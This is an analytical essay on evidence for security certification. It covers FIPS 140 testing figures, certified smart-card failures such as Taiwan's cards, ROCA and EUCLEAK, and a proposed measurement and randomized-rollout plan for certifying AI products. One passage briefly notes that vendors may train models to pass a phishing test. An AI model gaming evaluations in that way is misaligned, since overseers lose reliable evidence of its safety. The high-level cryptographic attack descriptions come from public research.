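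Counting published flaws in certified and uncertified products can give the wrong answer about which are safer. Suppose a certified firewall has 40 hidden flaws and an uncertified rival has 80. Governments use the certified one, so security researchers study it harder and find 30 percent of its flaws, but only 10 percent of the rival's. The public record then shows 12 flaws in the certified product and 8 in the rival, even though the rival has twice as many.

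The bias can also favor certified products. Profitable companies are more likely to have Common Criteria certificates and can probably afford better engineers, so their products might have fewer flaws even if the laboratories contributed nothing. Products also differ in what they do, and programmers have fewer chances to make mistakes in a smart card with a few simple functions than in an operating system.

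### Faults found during testing

The most favorable evidence comes from the FIPS 140 laboratories. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported figures from Annabelle Lee, then director of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). Of 164 modules submitted for evaluation, 80 had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. Of 332 algorithm implementations, 88 (27 percent) also had flaws, and almost every product had errors in its documentation.

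NIST was still collecting such figures from the laboratories every quarter in 2011. *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a NIST handout from that year, reports that 61 percent of modules and 8 percent of algorithms had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing.

NIST concluded that without the program, the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes vendors would have sold the modules as the laboratories received them. Some vendors probably use laboratory testing as a last round of debugging and would otherwise have found some of the faults themselves. The handout does not give the number of modules tested or distinguish flaws that expose keys from minor ones. The laboratories also supplied the counts, and their work looks more valuable when they find more flaws. Even so, if only a tenth of the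 flawed modules would have reached agencies unrepaired, testing stopped about six bad modules in every hundred.

The drop in faulty algorithms from 27 to 8 percent is harder to interpret. Vendors may have started running the known-answer tests themselves before they applied, which would be a benefit of the program. But the laboratories may also have changed what they counted. Judging a program only by the number of faults found would make it look worse as its vendors improved.

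The evidence for the Common Criteria is testimony rather than counts. Vendors, laboratories and officials told GAO in 2006 that evaluations uncovered flaws, which vendors then fixed, and that some vendors improved how they developed later products. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit. Eleven said that having evaluated products available helped them make purchasing decisions, and nine valued the documentation. Neither benefit shows that the products were more secure. Nearly four years after the purchase requirement took effect, GAO concluded that the program's effectiveness "has not been measured or documented" and recommended that the program adopt performance measures.

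### Taiwan's citizen cards

Failures in certified products are much better documented. Several involve RSA, an encryption method in which each public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. Recovering the primes from a well-made key is impractical, but if two keys share a prime, anyone can find it almost instantly by calculating the keys' greatest common divisor.

Taiwan issues smart cards that let citizens file taxes and sign documents online, and each card generates its own keys. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues examined more than two million RSA keys from the government's public directory and broke 184 of them. Of these, 103 shared a prime with another key, including 46 that all had the same prime. The researchers worked out how the cards were producing bad primes and used the pattern to break the other 81.

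Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the card's chip under the Common Criteria at a level slightly above 4, and the CMVP had certified the card and its operating system at FIPS 140-2 Level 2. The chip's random number generator sometimes got stuck in a short repeating cycle. The chip came with tests that should have caught this, but the Interior Ministry estimated that about 10,000 cards had been issued with the tests switched off.

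During certification, the vendor disclosed that the card could skip the tests, according to the researchers' website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (SmartFacts). The CMVP responded by limiting the FIPS 140 certificate to "FIPS mode," in which the tests ran, but the card could still be used in the other mode. The ministry blamed human error.

The ministry had begun issuing this type of card around 2006 or 2007, so the problem went unnoticed for about five years. When the researchers reported keys with shared primes in April 2012, the ministry replaced only the cards with those keys. After the researchers sent a longer list in 2013, it began tracing the rest of the batch through 408 registration offices.

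### ROCA and EUCLEAK

ROCA was a flaw in how chips made by the German company Infineon generated RSA keys. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes with a particular mathematical structure. An attacker who knew the structure could calculate a private key from the public one without touching the device. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the Czech university laboratory that helped discover the flaw, estimates that this calculation would cost $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a stronger 2048-bit key. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017 and thought the true number might be hundreds of times higher.

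Devices with the flaw had held FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates since at least 2012, but the researchers did not find the flaw until January 2017. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* confirms that BSI had certified the function and says that the certification revealed no mathematical weakness. The security company RSA argued in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) that an evaluation covers whether a vendor has implemented a function securely, and that the security of this function itself was never part of it. Both accounts can be true, since a laboratory can confirm that code follows its design without checking whether the design is sound.

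EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's software, lasted longer. When an affected chip signed a message, the duration of one step depended on a secret number. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, measured the small differences in timing from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used them to recover the signing key of a YubiKey, a small device people plug in to log in to websites. The attack requires a few minutes with the device, equipment costing at least €10,000 and considerable skill. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys because they still protect against phishing.

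He estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the two highest levels of vulnerability assessment. Infineon had a working patch about three months after he reported it. BSI later certified three chips with updated software while it continued to analyze other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

### Which failures testing could have prevented

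| Case | What the certificates covered | What failed | Time unnoticed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese cards | The chip, and the card in its safe mode | The random number generator, on cards with its tests off | About 5 years | Tests should have caught the chip's fault; the cards in use were outside the FIPS 140 certificate |
| ROCA | Chips and their key-generation software | The method of choosing primes | At least 5 years | Outside the tests |
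| EUCLEAK | Chips and their signing software | The timing of one step | About 14 years | No published attack, but a visible warning sign |

The Taiwanese case is the hardest to excuse because standard checks reliably detect a generator that repeats itself. Bernstein and colleagues recommend that certifiers assess the quality of random sources. The CMVP now issues separate certificates for these sources, as it did for the Go module.

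ROCA was a design flaw, like the suspected one in Dual EC. However, the researchers found it by studying the statistics of many keys from ordinary cards, without taking a chip apart. A laboratory could have done the same, and had good reason to after the Taiwanese study. The flaw remained in certified products for more than three years after that study appeared.

EUCLEAK comes closest to being a flaw that nobody knew to look for. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, which other researchers he quotes considered safe. But evaluators at these levels are supposed to look for secrets leaking through timing, and Roche was surprised to find timing variation in such a sensitive operation. Evaluators could have flagged the variation without knowing how to exploit it.

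The 80 evaluations were also not independent attempts to find the flaw. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report in *sec-certs* that the laboratory that first evaluated a product usually does the later evaluations too, because its methods and results are confidential. An AI authority could get more from repeated tests by sending each new version to a different laboratory.

These cases show that certified products can have serious flaws for years, but they don't show how often. Researchers publish the flaws that evaluators miss, while the ones that evaluators catch usually stay confidential.

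### Linking certificates to vulnerability records

Janovsky and colleagues collected the public records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates to look beyond individual cases. Their software compared each product's vendor, name and version with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of publicly known flaws. When they checked a random sample of 100 matched certificates by hand, 89 percent of the matches were correct.

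They found at least one known flaw for 362 certificates, about 7 percent of the total. The software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, so the other 93 percent were not necessarily free of flaws. About half of those 684 had a known flaw, but this share is probably too high, since products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them.

Of the flaws linked to certified products, 59 percent became public after certification. Evaluators could have looked up the other 41 percent, although some vendors may already have patched them in the certified version. The most common types of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, were much the same as in open-source software.

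Products that had met stricter requirements tended to have flaws that were less severe. For six of the nine requirements the researchers examined, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, the correlation between strictness and severity was between −0.24 and −0.35. (Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one.) The number of flaws hardly varied with strictness. The finding on severity is the best statistical evidence for thorough evaluation, but it is only a correlation. Vendors that choose stricter evaluations may also make simpler products or hire more careful programmers.

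The study has other considerable limits. The researchers left smart cards out of this analysis because their makers rarely report flaws to the database, so neither ROCA nor EUCLEAK could have affected the result. They counted flaws anywhere in a product, including in parts the certificate did not cover. They did not compare flaw rates in certified and uncertified products, so the study cannot show whether certification made products safer.

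Their data on repairs are more worrying. They read 25 updates that vendors had certified after a flaw became public. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were public before its product was first certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to tell users to keep it switched off. Several vendors said that the flaws were outside the boundary but kept their reasoning confidential.

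Certificates also gave product owners little help in tracing a shared component. In June 2017, four months before the ROCA vulnerability became public, an Austrian company's incident memo naming two affected products went to all EU governments. Estonia did not realize until September that its national identity cards were vulnerable. The cards used a different certified chip from the products in the memo but ran the same Infineon software. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

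### What an AI authority should record

An authority can avoid many of these gaps by starting to collect data before its rule takes effect. It will need several metrics, because a vendor or laboratory can improve any one of them without making products safer.

| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Failure rates of products agencies already use | Vendors may improve products early, in anticipation of the rule |
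| Faults found per evaluation | Severity, and whether the product was already on sale with the fault | A low count may mean good products or lenient laboratories |
| Incidents by certified status | Harmful replies per million requests, with the version and settings | Staff may report problems with some products more readily |
| Time to fix | Days from the first report until agencies have a working repair | A vendor may declare a partial repair complete |
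| Cost per defect | All vendor, laboratory and government costs, divided by serious faults fixed | A laboratory may count one fault several times |

Recording whether a product was already on sale when it was tested would fix the main weakness in NIST's figures. If an agency was already using a chatbot when a laboratory found that it gave the wrong appeal deadline, the vendor had evidently not caught the fault itself. If laboratories start finding fewer faults, the authority could check whether they are missing more by sending them products with deliberate faults, as NVLAP does. If the laboratories still find the deliberate faults, the other products they test have probably improved.

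The authority should compare incident rates, not totals. A certified assistant with 40 harmful replies in 20 million requests has a rate of 2 per million. An uncertified one with 10 in 2 million has a rate of 5 per million, even though its total is lower. Grading a random sample of replies from each product would reduce the effect of uneven reporting. For each serious incident in a certified product, the authority should also determine why certification didn't catch the fault. It may need to widen the tests if they didn't cover the fault, retrain or replace the laboratory if it missed the fault, or develop a new test if nobody had known to look for it.

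Each certificate should name the product's underlying model and main components. If someone discovers that a model leaks users' documents, the authority can identify every affected product in minutes and start timing the repairs.

The cost per defect helps show whether the money would be better spent another way. Suppose routine tests of 200 products cost vendors $11,000 each and government review costs $1 million, for a total of $3.2 million. If the tests lead vendors to fix 80 serious faults in products already on sale, the cost is $40,000 per fault. If outsiders would report similar faults for $10,000, the lower reward that Drimer and colleagues proposed, the authority should shift some of its budget to rewards.

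### Starting the rule at random

AI models may improve even without the rule, so comparing records from before and after it cannot establish what caused a change, however good the records are. The authority could separate the rule's effect from other improvements by phasing in the requirement and choosing at random which products it covers first.

Suppose agencies use 120 AI products. The authority sends each one 1,500 phishing requests through ordinary agency accounts, and 48 products, or 40 percent, fail. It then picks 60 of the 120 products at random and requires them to get a certificate within a year, while the other 60 get an extra year. At the end of the first year, it tests all 120 again with new requests.

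| Group | Share failing before the rule | Share failing a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate required in the first year | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Certificate required a year later | 40 percent | 30 percent |

The rule accounts for about 20 of the 30 percentage points in the before-and-after drop. Judging by the second group, the other 10 points would probably have come without it. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 20-point estimate is about 14 points either way. At the prices assumed earlier, the two rounds of testing cost about $190,000.

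Smaller effects are much harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 30 percent, the authority would need about 290 products in each group, probably more than agencies buy. The authority should therefore also compare the products' average failure rates, which show improvements too small to turn a fail into a pass.

Products built on the same model should go into the same group. Otherwise, a developer that fixes its model for the first group will also improve products in the second. Grouping products this way leaves fewer independent comparisons and widens the margin of error. Vendors in the first group could fairly complain that they have to pay a year before their competitors, so the authority should pay for their first tests.

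Vendors may have trained their models to pass the phishing test, so the authority should also judge the rule by grading everyday replies from both groups for other kinds of harm. Similarly, the Gujarat researchers measured what the factories discharged as well as the accuracy of the auditors' reports.

### An expiry date

The requirement should lapse after three years unless there is evidence that it works. M-26-04 already has an expiry date, but OMB can extend it without showing any benefit. An AI rule could set the conditions for renewal before the first test, such as a drop of at least 10 percentage points in the share of products that fail and a limit on the cost per serious defect. GAO or another outside body should judge the results, because the authority's budget would depend on them.

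If the trial is inconclusive, the rule should not end automatically, and the authority should get one more year to collect data. If the estimated effect were 10 points with a margin of error of 14, for example, the rule might be useless or very effective.

This plan works much better for common faults, such as wrong answers about benefits, than for rare disasters. If a model's help is likely to make a difference in a major cyberattack only once in ten years, three years without an incident are almost no evidence that certification made models safer. The authority would have to judge the expert tests for such disasters by whether they find dangerous abilities that developers missed, and whether evaluators can find ones that the authority has planted.
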